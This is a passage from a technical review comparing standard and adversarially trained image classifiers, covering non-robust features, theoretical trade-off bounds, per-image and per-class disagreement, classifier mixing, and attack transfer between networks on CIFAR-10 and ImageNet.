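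A larger budget can also reduce clean accuracy without adding much robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two robust PreActResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one of which faced stronger attacks late in training. That network had lower clean accuracy than the other (77.6% versus 82.1%) and about the same accuracy under AutoAttack (50.9% versus 50.7%).

Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers, whose weights can be inspected directly, to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the digit, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. A classifier given standard training on only the strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Nobody can list a deep network's features this way, so testing whether deep networks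 differ in the same respect requires changing the training images.

### Training on selected features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For two classes labelled ±1, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is *robust* if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

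average of [ minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A *non-robust feature* is useful but fails this test. In the worked example, an attack with a budget of 0.30 reduces the strong feature's correlation from 0.9 to 0.6 and each weak feature's correlation from about 0.15 to about −0.15.

Their first experiment rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set so that it contained only the features one network used. For each photograph x, they took an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 steps until the network's representation of it matched the representation of x. They gave the adjusted photograph the label of x. Patterns that did not affect the representation stayed as they were in the unrelated photograph, so on average they did not predict the new label. They then used standard training to fit a new network to the rebuilt images, and tested it on ordinary photographs.

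| Training images | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Original | adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network's features | standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from a standard network's features | standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

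Networks trained on the two rebuilt sets had similar clean accuracies, but only the one trained on the set based on a robust network's features had any real robustness. It was trained without adversarial examples, so its robustness came from the training images. It was still much less robust than the adversarially trained network.

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to classify ordinary photographs from non-robust features alone. They changed each training photograph, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, until a standard network assigned it to a different class, and then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled, such as an obvious cat labelled "dog". A new network given standard training on these pictures still classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected by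 chance.

That result used randomly chosen target classes, and the perturbations may have added some robust features of the target. A stricter version used one fixed target for each class, such as "dog" for every cat. The visible content was then consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned from it would do worse than chance on the test photographs. Accuracy was still 43.7%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones.

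These experiments also help explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Across five architectures with standard training, the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled those that had learned most from the relabelled images. If these networks share non-robust features, an attack on one should mislead the others but have less effect on a robust network.

The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that a standard network can learn from patterns no person would notice. It doesn't measure how much those patterns influence a standard network that can also learn from the visible content, and neither experiment measured how often a standard and a robust network disagree.

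### What later tests changed

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiments on CIFAR-10 and obtained accuracies of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. The results for rebuilt images held up less well. A network with standard training on images rebuilt from a robust network's features had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% at 8/255 for the adversarially trained network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also found low robustness in a network trained on such images, with 12.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

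Li and colleagues also question whether non-robust features are really features. They trained networks on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images without labels, using methods such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, and then fitted a linear classifier to the networks' representations. In the worst case across four training methods, images with robust features gave 79% of the accuracy that ordinary photographs gave, and images with non-robust features gave 31%. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to learning from labels. This limits how informative the features are about the pictures, but the standard and robust networks compared here both learn from labels, so the shortcuts can still make them disagree.

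Some attacks may not involve predictive features. Crawford and colleagues tested whether perturbations that fooled a standard ResNet-50 also affected four copies trained with different seeds. At a budget of 1/255, 64% of the successful perturbations barely changed the copies' output, which suggests that they exploited weaknesses specific to the original network. At 8/255, the share was 0.2%. The features of adversarially trained networks also took larger perturbations to manipulate, with an average ℓ∞ size of 0.051, compared with 0.013 for standard networks.

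Robust and non-robust features are also less separate than in the model of strong and weak features. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the patterns that people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose within the shape of the dog. To test this, they trained networks on relabelled images, where only non-robust features should predict the label, and measured their accuracy on images rebuilt from robust networks' features. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, accuracy would be at chance.

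With random targets, accuracy was 21–23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. With fixed targets, it was 11–14% on CIFAR-10 and 22–24% on a nine-class ImageNet, where chance is 11%. The fixed-target figures are lower limits, because any robust features the network learned would lower its accuracy. The overlap is therefore real, but the stricter fixed-target test shows only a small effect on CIFAR-10.

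The same paper directly compares a standard and a robust network on rebuilt test images, which is rare. The robust networks had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | Nine-class ImageNet, standard | Nine-class ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 94.1% | 86.5% | 94.8% | 82.9% |
| Rebuilt from a standard network's features | 58.3% | 9.9% | 51.9% | 44.1% |
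| Rebuilt from a robust network's features | 69.2% | 86.5% | 54.6% | 51.7% |

On CIFAR-10, a second standard network could use some of the first standard network's features, but the robust network did no better than guessing on images rebuilt from them. The second standard network and the robust network must have disagreed on at least 48% of these images. The robust network probably responded to the unrelated photograph from which each rebuilt image started, since that is what a person would mostly see. The standard network could, however, use many of the robust network's features. Its accuracy was 79.9% on images rebuilt from a robust network with a budget of 1/16 and 56.3% at a budget of 1, so the overlap seems to shrink as robustness increases. This contrast was much weaker on ImageNet, although those results come from smaller networks and 64-by-64-pixel images.

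Entanglement may also explain why networks gain so little robustness from standard training on the rebuilt images. Crawford and colleagues argue that a pattern that appears robust in one network contains smaller, brittle patterns, which another network can learn instead. When they used a network trained on the rebuilt images to rebuild the images again, the results looked more like those from a standard network than those from a robust one. Removing non-robust features from the data is therefore not enough to stop a network from finding new ones.

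### Features that share dimensions

Whether a feature is brittle may also depend on how the network stores it. A network can represent more features than its representation has dimensions, an arrangement called *superposition*. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere. If the representation h is a sum of unit-length directions vᵢ, each multiplied by the strength aᵢ of its feature, reading off feature j gives

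vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

The sum on the right is interference. It stays small on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that ordinary images never contain.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues first published this explanation in 2025 (*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, 2026). They trained small linear networks with fewer dimensions than classes and used the interference to calculate which perturbation should work best. The perturbations that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

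They also tested vision transformers on CIFAR-10. With a two-dimensional representation, the interference between classes correlated at 0.89 with how attacks changed the logits of classes other than the original and the target. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Most CIFAR-10 classifiers have far more than ten dimensions but may not use them all. A strong penalty on large weights reduced one transformer's 384 dimensions to about six effective ones, and the correlation rose to 0.79.

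If interference matters in larger networks, the same pattern could be robust in one network and brittle in another, and adversarial training might rearrange features instead of dropping them. Stevinson and colleagues leave the effect of adversarial training to future work, so there is no evidence yet that differences in interference make standard and robust networks disagree. They also present superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability.

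### Whether the networks have to diverge

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, no amount of data or computation produces a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust. This result depends on the strong feature being wrong 5% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues point to similar problems in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training finds one that is accurate and not robust. On those problems, the standard and adversarially trained classifiers would give the same answer to every clean input and differ only under attack.

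In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (October 2026), Morris, Murray and Stinson prove a general limit on how far the two kinds of classifier can diverge. They compare the Bayes classifier, which gives every input its more probable label, with a robust classifier, which minimises the error rate under attacks of size up to ε. Within any bounded region, the robust classifier's boundary lies within Cε of the Bayes boundary if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and within C√ε if it may have corners, where C is a constant that does not depend on ε.

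The proof is geometric. Suppose the robust classifier assigns class 1 to a point at distance D outside the region where class 1 is more probable. Reassigning a ball around that point to the other class would reduce the error by an amount proportional to D, because the other class's lead grows with distance from the Bayes boundary. It would also create a new boundary that an attacker can exploit, which would increase the error by an amount proportional to ε divided by the ball's radius. If the Bayes boundary has corners, the radius can be only about as large as D, so the change lowers the total error whenever D² exceeds some multiple of ε. The robust classifier is already optimal, so D can be at most of order √ε. If the boundary is smooth, the ball's radius can be fixed, which reduces the limit on D to order ε.

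| | Tsipras and colleagues | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | Two | Two |
| Inputs | One two-valued feature and many bell-shaped ones | Continuous densities, with one class clearly more probable on each side of the boundary |
| Classifiers allowed | Any | Any |
| Budget | At least 2η, enough to swap the classes' weak features | Any ε up to 1, but the bound is informative only when ε is small |
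| Conclusion | High clean accuracy forces low robust accuracy | The robust boundary stays near the Bayes boundary |

Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on simple classifiers, and describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers. But that theorem covers all classifiers, so the difference between the two results can be explained by their assumptions about the data and the budget, not by a richer class of functions. In the setup of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature takes only the values +1 and −1, so the inputs have no continuous density and Morris and colleagues' theorem does not apply. Adding a little noise to the strong feature would give the inputs a continuous density, but C could then be so large that the bound allows almost any boundary at ε = 0.30. At very small budgets the results are compatible, because even a robust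 classifier then does best by using the weak features.

The 2026 theorem is of limited use for real photographs. It limits the distance between two boundaries, but not the share of images that fall between them. With thousands of dimensions, even a thin layer can contain many images. The constant C also grows with the dimension. The version for finite training sets requires at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples, where d is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values and a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255, that is more than 10^6,900 images.

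Practical results suggest that at least part of the accuracy gap is avoidable. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle, but notes that additional unlabelled data has improved it. Extra synthetic images are probably also part of the reason the gap between the two WideResNet-28-10s on RobustBench is so small. Extra data could not have closed the gap in the model of strong and weak features, which already assumes an unlimited supply. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that data would help in practice because a network that has to ignore non-robust features gets less information from each photograph, so it needs more photographs to learn the robust ones well.

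## Which ordinary photographs the two networks treat differently

Adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns, so it should differ most from a standard network on photographs that are hard to label without those patterns. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, by Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, has the closest published comparison of individual images. They trained ResNet-18s with and without adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three seeds each. The adversarial training used ten PGD steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

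| Data set | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 94.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 74.0% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | standard | 76.1% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial | 49.1% | 19.3% |

These robust networks are weak by current standards, partly because the researchers used them after 40 of 200 passes through the training set. Given their accuracies on CIFAR-10, a standard and a robust network must give different labels to between 20.5% and 31.5% of the test images. Seguin and colleagues looked at the scores that determine those labels.

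### Confidence on individual images

The standard networks' top logits are spread fairly evenly around a high average. The robust networks' top logits are mostly low, with a long tail of high values. The *logit gap*, the difference between the highest and second-highest logit, is also smaller in the robust networks, where it is most often near zero and rarely exceeds 5. A gap of 5 makes the first class about 150 times as probable as the second, compared with 1.6 times for a gap of 0.5.

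Within a robust network, attacks are least likely to succeed on images with large gaps. Attacks on the standard networks succeeded on every image, however large its gap.

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, found the same drop in confidence much more widely. They compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with standard networks of the same architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The robust networks were generally less confident on unaltered images, and much less confident when they were wrong. On CIFAR-10, their calibration error, a measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, averaged 0.19, compared with 0.67 for standard networks. The 0.67 cannot be an ordinary average over images, because a network that is always certain and right 95% of the time would score only 0.05, so the direction of the difference is more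 informative than its size.

Adversarial training also changes which images a network is confident about. Seguin and colleagues ranked the 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images in each class by each network's confidence, then counted the images whose rank differed by more than 500 places between two networks. They found that 11.8% of images differed this much between a standard and a robust network, but only 1.1% between two robust networks with different seeds. Two unrelated rankings would give 25%, so the difference between the two kinds of network is large.

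Seguin and colleagues found that both kinds of network were confident about some frogs on plain white backgrounds and unsure about ambiguous pictures. The standard network was also confident about many frogs in more complex scenes, where the robust network was not. For some frogs on plain backgrounds, the robust network was confident and the standard one was not. The researchers connect this with earlier evidence that robust networks rely more on shape, which is easier to make out against a plain background. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on example pictures, and they did not measure how plain the backgrounds were.

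### Different lists of likely classes

The two kinds of network also differ in which other labels they rank highly for an image. Seguin and colleagues measured this with the *average overlap*, the mean of the top-k overlaps up to a chosen k:

AO(k) = (1/k) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ overlapᵢ

In the earlier example, with overlaps of 1, 1/2 and 2/3, AO(3) is 0.72. The first class counts in every term, so a mismatch at the top lowers AO(3) more than one further down. On both data sets, a robust network's lists overlapped more with another robust network's than with a standard network's.

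Much of the difference between the two kinds of network lies in how they rank the classes for a particular photograph, rather than for cats in general. The researchers tested this by shuffling the images within each class, so that they compared one network's list for one cat with another network's list for a different cat. If robust networks simply ranked "dog" second for every cat and standard networks ranked "frog" second, shuffling would not have changed the overlap. But the higher overlap between robust networks disappeared on CIFAR-10 and shrank on CIFAR-100.

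Visual similarity may be part of the reason the two networks differ. For five example photographs, Seguin and colleagues found the test images with the most similar logits in each network. The robust network's matches shared the example's colours and shapes, but some belonged to other classes. The standard network's matches looked more varied but mostly belonged to the example's class.

### Teaching robustness through the scores

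To test whether these differences matter for robustness, Seguin and colleagues used *knowledge distillation*, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. The students were trained only on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, each with ten target logits, so any robustness they gained had to come from those targets. The researchers altered the targets in several ways.

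| Target logits | Student's clean accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher's logits, unchanged | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Top logit kept, other nine shuffled among the classes | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's wrong labels corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust teacher's values in the standard teacher's class order | 87.9% | 0% |

A student trained on unchanged targets reached nearly three quarters of its teacher's robust accuracy. Keeping the top three logits in place and shuffling the rest preserved almost 80% of the student's robustness. Preserving 99% required keeping the top seven in place, so even fairly unlikely classes carry some useful information.

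The third row of the table shows that a label and a confidence level are not enough to give the student any robustness, although the second row seems to show otherwise. The robust teacher mislabelled 19.6% of the training photographs. When the researchers swapped its top logit with that of the correct class on those photographs, the student's robustness vanished. The useful information was in the teacher's errors, such as which cats it labelled as dogs.

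The target in the last row combines the outputs of the two kinds of network. Suppose the robust teacher's highest logits for a photograph are 3 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 1 for deer, and the standard teacher's order is cat, frog, dog. The combined target is 3 for cat, 2.5 for frog and 1 for dog. It keeps the robust teacher's confidence on each image but uses the standard teacher's ranking of the classes. The resulting student had no robustness, and its layers separated attacked images almost as poorly as a standard network's.

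This result shows that low confidence on the right images is not enough to make a student robust. It is weaker evidence that the order of the less likely classes is essential. A standard network labels almost all of its training photographs correctly, so using its class order also removes the robust teacher's errors. The third row shows that removing those errors can destroy robustness, at least when the other logits are shuffled. A cleaner test would correct the errors and keep the rest of the robust teacher's order.

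The experiments are also about how students acquire robustness. They do not show that the class order makes an adversarially trained network robust, or why such a network labels a photograph differently from a standard one. Robust teachers from late in training were still robust, but their students no longer became robust. Seguin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because by then the teachers' logit gaps on the training photographs were about as large as a standard network's.

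### Why cats lose more than ships

The two kinds of network also differ much more on some classes than on others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained PreAct-ResNet-18s both ways on CIFAR-10, again with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They list the clean errors for the two hardest and the two easiest classes under standard training.

| Class | Clean error, standard | Clean error, robust | Increase in points | Robust error divided by standard |
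|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 3.1 |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 2.7 |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 3.4 |

The two networks must therefore label at least 23.5% of the cats differently, but possibly as few as 2.9% of the ships. Adversarial training also protects cats the least. Under attack, the robust network still mislabels 82.7% of them, compared with 34.3% of cars.

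The pattern is less clear in relative terms, since the error roughly triples for both cats and cars. Hard classes may lose more points because adversarial training multiplies error rates that were already higher. Xu and colleagues argue that the lower average accuracy alone does not explain the differences between classes. They support this with a model in which adversarial training shifts the decision boundary in favour of the easier class.

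The model has two equally common classes, one more spread out than the other. In a one-dimensional example, the compact class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The classifier assigns everything below a threshold to the compact class. An attacker can move every input up to one unit towards the other class, so the robust classifier has to solve the same problem with means of −1 and 1.

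| Classifier | Best threshold | Clean error, compact class | Clean error, spread-out class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Robust | 0.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |

The threshold moves because the compact class is denser near its mean. When the attack brings the classes closer together, assigning more of the inputs that could belong to either class to the compact one causes fewer errors overall. The two classifiers disagree on the 5.2% of inputs that fall between their thresholds, and the robust classifier is right on about a third of these.

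In this model, adversarial training reduces errors on the easier class. On CIFAR-10, however, errors rose even on easy classes such as cars and ships, so a shifted boundary can explain only part of the change. Adversarial training must also remove information that helps with every class, as the weak-features account would predict.

Cats are probably hard to classify because several other classes resemble them. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) finds that cats are close in meaning to dogs, birds and deer and far from cars and trucks, and that errors are much more likely among the animal classes. A perturbation of a given size can change the network's answer from cat to dog more easily than from car to frog.

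The same classes are hard for many robust networks. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, using a score based on how far the correct class leads the others in probability. Cats had the lowest score in 13 networks and dogs in the other four. Since the networks were trained with different methods, the difficulty probably comes mainly from the images.

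Shah and colleagues also report that the gap between the best and worst classes is wider in more robust networks, but the gap can widen simply because all the scores are higher. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average score, is lower in more robust networks. It averages 0.15 for the five networks with the highest robust accuracy and 0.24 for the five with the lowest.

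### Hard photographs in the training set

Some photographs are much harder to classify than others of the same class. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) rated each CIFAR-10 training photograph by how often networks mislabelled it during training. They then trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or only the 10,000 hardest of the 50,000 photographs.

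| Training photographs | Standard training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.5% | 61.6% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

Standard training worked almost equally well on both sets of photographs. Adversarial training on the hard set mostly failed, with robust accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing.

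Lee and colleagues explain this by extending the model of strong and weak features. In their version, a hard photograph has only weak features and a "memorisation feature", a detail that identifies that particular training image. A standard network can learn from the weak features, but an adversarially trained one ignores them and learns the identifying detail, which is of little use on new photographs.

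Researchers tested for memorisation by training one robust network with the 5,000 hardest photographs and another without them. The first reached a robust accuracy of up to 100% on those photographs, and the second scored 0%. But networks could classify many easy photographs under attack without having trained on them. Giving the 5,000 hardest photographs random labels had little effect on robust accuracy on the test set, though it lowered clean accuracy.

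Training on hard photographs still helps the robust network classify unaltered images. When Lee and colleagues removed the 10,000 hardest from the full training set, the network's clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%, while its robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.4%. Removing the 10,000 easiest left clean accuracy at 87.3% and lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%. Keeping every photograph but training the network towards less certain labels on the harder ones raised robust accuracy to 54.0%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

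Lee and colleagues compare the two kinds of training, and their model suggests that a standard and a robust network should disagree more on hard photographs, but they do not test this. If a test photograph lacks strong features, a standard network can still use the weak ones, while a robust network has little it can use. This would fit the frogs in complex scenes that only the standard network labelled confidently. One could test the prediction by rating the difficulty of the test images and counting how often the two networks' labels differ at each level.

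### ImageNet and newer robust networks

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Seguin and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, or with the much more accurate robust networks now available. Recent work covers only parts of this comparison. Reznik and colleagues used ImageNet networks but tested robust networks on synthetic images. Shah and colleagues included five robust ImageNet networks but no standard ones.

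A new comparison would be valuable because the robust networks in the original one were about 20 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the standard ones. Some of the differences in how the networks rank images by confidence may come from this accuracy gap rather than from the training method.

Some standard and adversarially trained networks have nearly equal clean accuracy. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* lists networks trained on ImageNet100, a version of ImageNet with a hundred classes. A standard ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 79.0%, and one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 has 79.3%. Under attack, their accuracies fall to 45.9% and 73.6%. For DenseNet-161, the clean accuracies are 83.3% and 83.2%. If these pairs disagreed more than networks that differ only in their seed, a gap in clean accuracy could not be the reason. At a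 budget of 3, the ResNet-50's clean accuracy drops to 69.9%, so the accuracy gap could again explain extra disagreement.

### Combining the two networks

Differences in confidence also make it possible to combine the two networks. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, take a weighted average of their probabilities:

p_mix = (1 − α) · p_standard + α · p_robust, with α between ½ and 1

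The mixture chooses the class with the highest average probability. Suppose α = 0.8 and, for an unaltered photograph of a cat, the robust network gives "cat" 35% and "dog" 45%, while the standard network gives "cat" 98% and "dog" 1%. The mixture gives "cat" about 48% and "dog" about 36%, so the standard network corrects the robust network's error. Suppose instead that an attacker alters the photograph so that the standard network gives "dog" 99%, but the robust network still gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 20%. The mixture still chooses "cat", with about 48% against 36% for "dog".

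Robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even when the right answers are on attacked images and the wrong ones are on clean images. Standard networks are often extremely confident in their wrong answers on attacked images.

The rule is also guaranteed to choose the robust network's label if that network gives it a probability at least (1 − α)/α higher than any other class's for every perturbation within the budget. This is because even an attacker with complete control of the standard network can shift the balance between two classes by at most 1 − α. For α = 0.8, the required lead is 25 percentage points. Averaging logits would give no such guarantee, because an attacker could make the standard network's logits arbitrarily large.

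*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) improves the mixture without retraining either network. It gives the standard network's chosen class a probability of 1, which removes the difference between that network's confident and unconfident answers. It then transforms the robust network's logits in four steps.

1. Rescale the logits for each image to a mean of zero and a variance of one.
2. Add a constant c and apply a function that pushes low values towards zero.
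3. Raise the results to a power p, keeping their signs, so that large values grow relative to small ones.
4. Multiply by a constant s and convert the results to probabilities.

The transformation widens large leads and narrows small ones. The mixture then uses the standard network's label unless the robust network scores its own label higher than the standard network's by more than (1 − α)/α. A search over 512 combinations sets the constants s, p and c, and each combination determines α.

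| Data set | Clean, standard | Clean, robust | Clean, MixedNUTS | Under attack, robust | Under attack, MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% | 93.27% | 95.19% | 71.07% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% | 75.22% | 83.08% | 42.67% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% | 78.92% | 81.48% | 59.56% | 58.50% |

MixedNUTS closes about half of the gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and just over a third on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It loses 0.9 to 1.4 points of robust accuracy, measured with a version of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture. Running both networks takes about 25% more computation than running the robust one alone on CIFAR-10, and about twice as much on ImageNet.

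To choose the constants, the method assumes that the standard network is right on every unaltered photograph that the robust network labels correctly. The researchers call exceptions "exceedingly rare" but do not count them. Exceptions cannot exceed the standard network's error rate, which is 1.5% on CIFAR-10, 8.6% on CIFAR-100 and 13.8% on ImageNet. Wald and colleagues' figures for standard CIFAR-10 networks with different seeds imply that each is right on nearly half of the photographs the other gets wrong. A robust network is probably also right on some of the photographs that a standard network gets wrong. These exceptions would not harm the mixture, which could even gain from them when the robust network is confident enough to override the standard one.

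## Images built to make the networks disagree

A standard and a robust network give most ordinary photographs the same label, and it is often unclear why they differ on the rest. Researchers can also construct images to make the two networks disagree. The simplest way is to attack one network and give the resulting image to the other.

### Attacks transfer better in one direction

An attack *transfers* if a perturbation computed from one network's gradients also makes another network misclassify the image. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured transfer within and between standard and robust networks, using nine attacks and 181 networks. The ℓ∞ budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The robust networks came from RobustBench, and some use defences other than adversarial training.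 The table gives error rates averaged over the nine attacks. The ranges cover three robust source networks: the least robust, the median and the most robust.

| Source of the attack | CIFAR-10, standard targets | CIFAR-10, robust targets | ImageNet, standard targets | ImageNet, robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Standard networks | 77.4% | 14.8% | 57.4% | 30.0% |
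| Robust network | 20.7–28.2% | 19.4–21.3% | 29.6–32.4% | 31.8–32.7% |

Attacks on standard networks hardly transfer to robust ones. These attacks add 71 points to the error of other standard networks on CIFAR-10, but only 2.5 points to that of robust networks. Attacks on robust networks transfer somewhat better to standard ones, adding 15 to 22 points to their error on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 8 on ImageNet.

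Part of that increase comes from one attack, LGV, which continues to train the source network at a high learning rate before attacking it. Fenaux and colleagues suspect this extra training makes the source less robust. Without LGV, the increase is 11 to 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 to 5 on ImageNet.

Attacking a standard network reliably makes the two kinds of network disagree. When AutoAttack built CIFAR-10 images to fool a standard network, standard networks misclassified 96.6% of them and robust networks 13.9%. A standard and a robust network must therefore disagree on at least 82.7% of these images on average. When AutoAttack targeted the median robust network instead, standard networks misclassified 16.6% of the images and robust networks 25.1%, so the minimum disagreement was only 8.5%.

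The account based on strong and weak features predicts that attacks on standard networks will hardly transfer to robust ones, and it does not predict much transfer from robust networks to standard ones. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature has little influence on the standard classifier, so attacking that feature should have little effect on it. The transfer that Fenaux and colleagues measured suggests that real standard networks also use some of the features that robust networks rely on.

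### Slightly robust networks as the source

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, seem to contradict part of this result. They made adversarial images using standard and adversarially trained versions of four small ImageNet architectures, then tested the images on both versions of eight larger architectures. Images from robust networks transferred better to both standard and robust targets. Standard targets had 26.6% accuracy on images from robust sources and 32.9% on images from standard sources. For robust targets, the figures were 13.2% and 48.1%.

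The robust networks in this experiment had a training budget of only 2/255, while the attack had a budget of 16/255, four times the one Fenaux and colleagues used on ImageNet. The small training budget probably matters most. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, attacked ResNet-50s with different ℓ2 training budgets. Each attack aimed for a particular wrong class and succeeded only if the target network chose that class. These are the success rates on some of their standard target networks, again with an attack budget of 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

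| Standard target network | Source with standard training | Source trained with budget 0.1 | Source trained with budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

For convolutional networks such as DenseNet and VGG, success was highest with a source budget of about 0.1 and kept falling at budgets above 1. Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust network uses features that overlap with those of every standard network they tested. A strongly robust network does not use many of the features that standard networks rely on, so attacks on it leave those features unchanged. In an earlier CIFAR-10 experiment by Springer and colleagues, success also peaked, at a source budget of about 1/16, but the gain was slight when any wrong label counted as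 a success.

Attacks on the standard ResNet-50 did not transfer to robust networks trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, a perturbation of 16/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length of about 24, eight times that training budget. Robust networks can therefore withstand much larger perturbations when the attacker designs them against a standard network. The success rate rose as the network used to design the attack became more robust.

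### Asking two networks for different labels

An ordinary attack starts from a photograph and stays within a perturbation budget. The search for a controversial stimulus needs neither. The researcher chooses two networks, f and g, and two classes, A and B, and searches for an image x that minimises

L(x) = −log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

where f(A | x) is the probability that f gives to class A. If f gives "lion" 90% and g gives "race car" 90%, the loss is about 0.21. If f gives "lion" 99% but g gives "race car" only 1%, the loss is about 4.6. The search therefore has to raise both probabilities. Nobody has to know the correct label in advance, because two networks that confidently choose different classes cannot both be right.

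The result depends strongly on which images the search can reach. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) started from random noise and adjusted every pixel of small images. It used a related score, the smallest of four numbers: f's probability for A, g's probability for B, one minus f's probability for B, and one minus g's probability for A. For pairs of standard networks, the images usually looked meaningless to people. A pixel search can use any pattern that raises the first two probabilities, and standard networks respond to patterns that people do not recognise.

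Reznik and colleagues instead searched over the inputs to BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet to turn 128 random numbers and a choice of class into a picture. They allowed the class input to be a mixture of classes A and B, which added two numbers to the search.

1. Start from random values for the 128 numbers and equal weights for the two classes.
2. Draw 22 variations, generate a picture from each, and calculate the loss.
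3. Move the search towards the variations with the lowest loss.
4. Repeat for up to 500 rounds.

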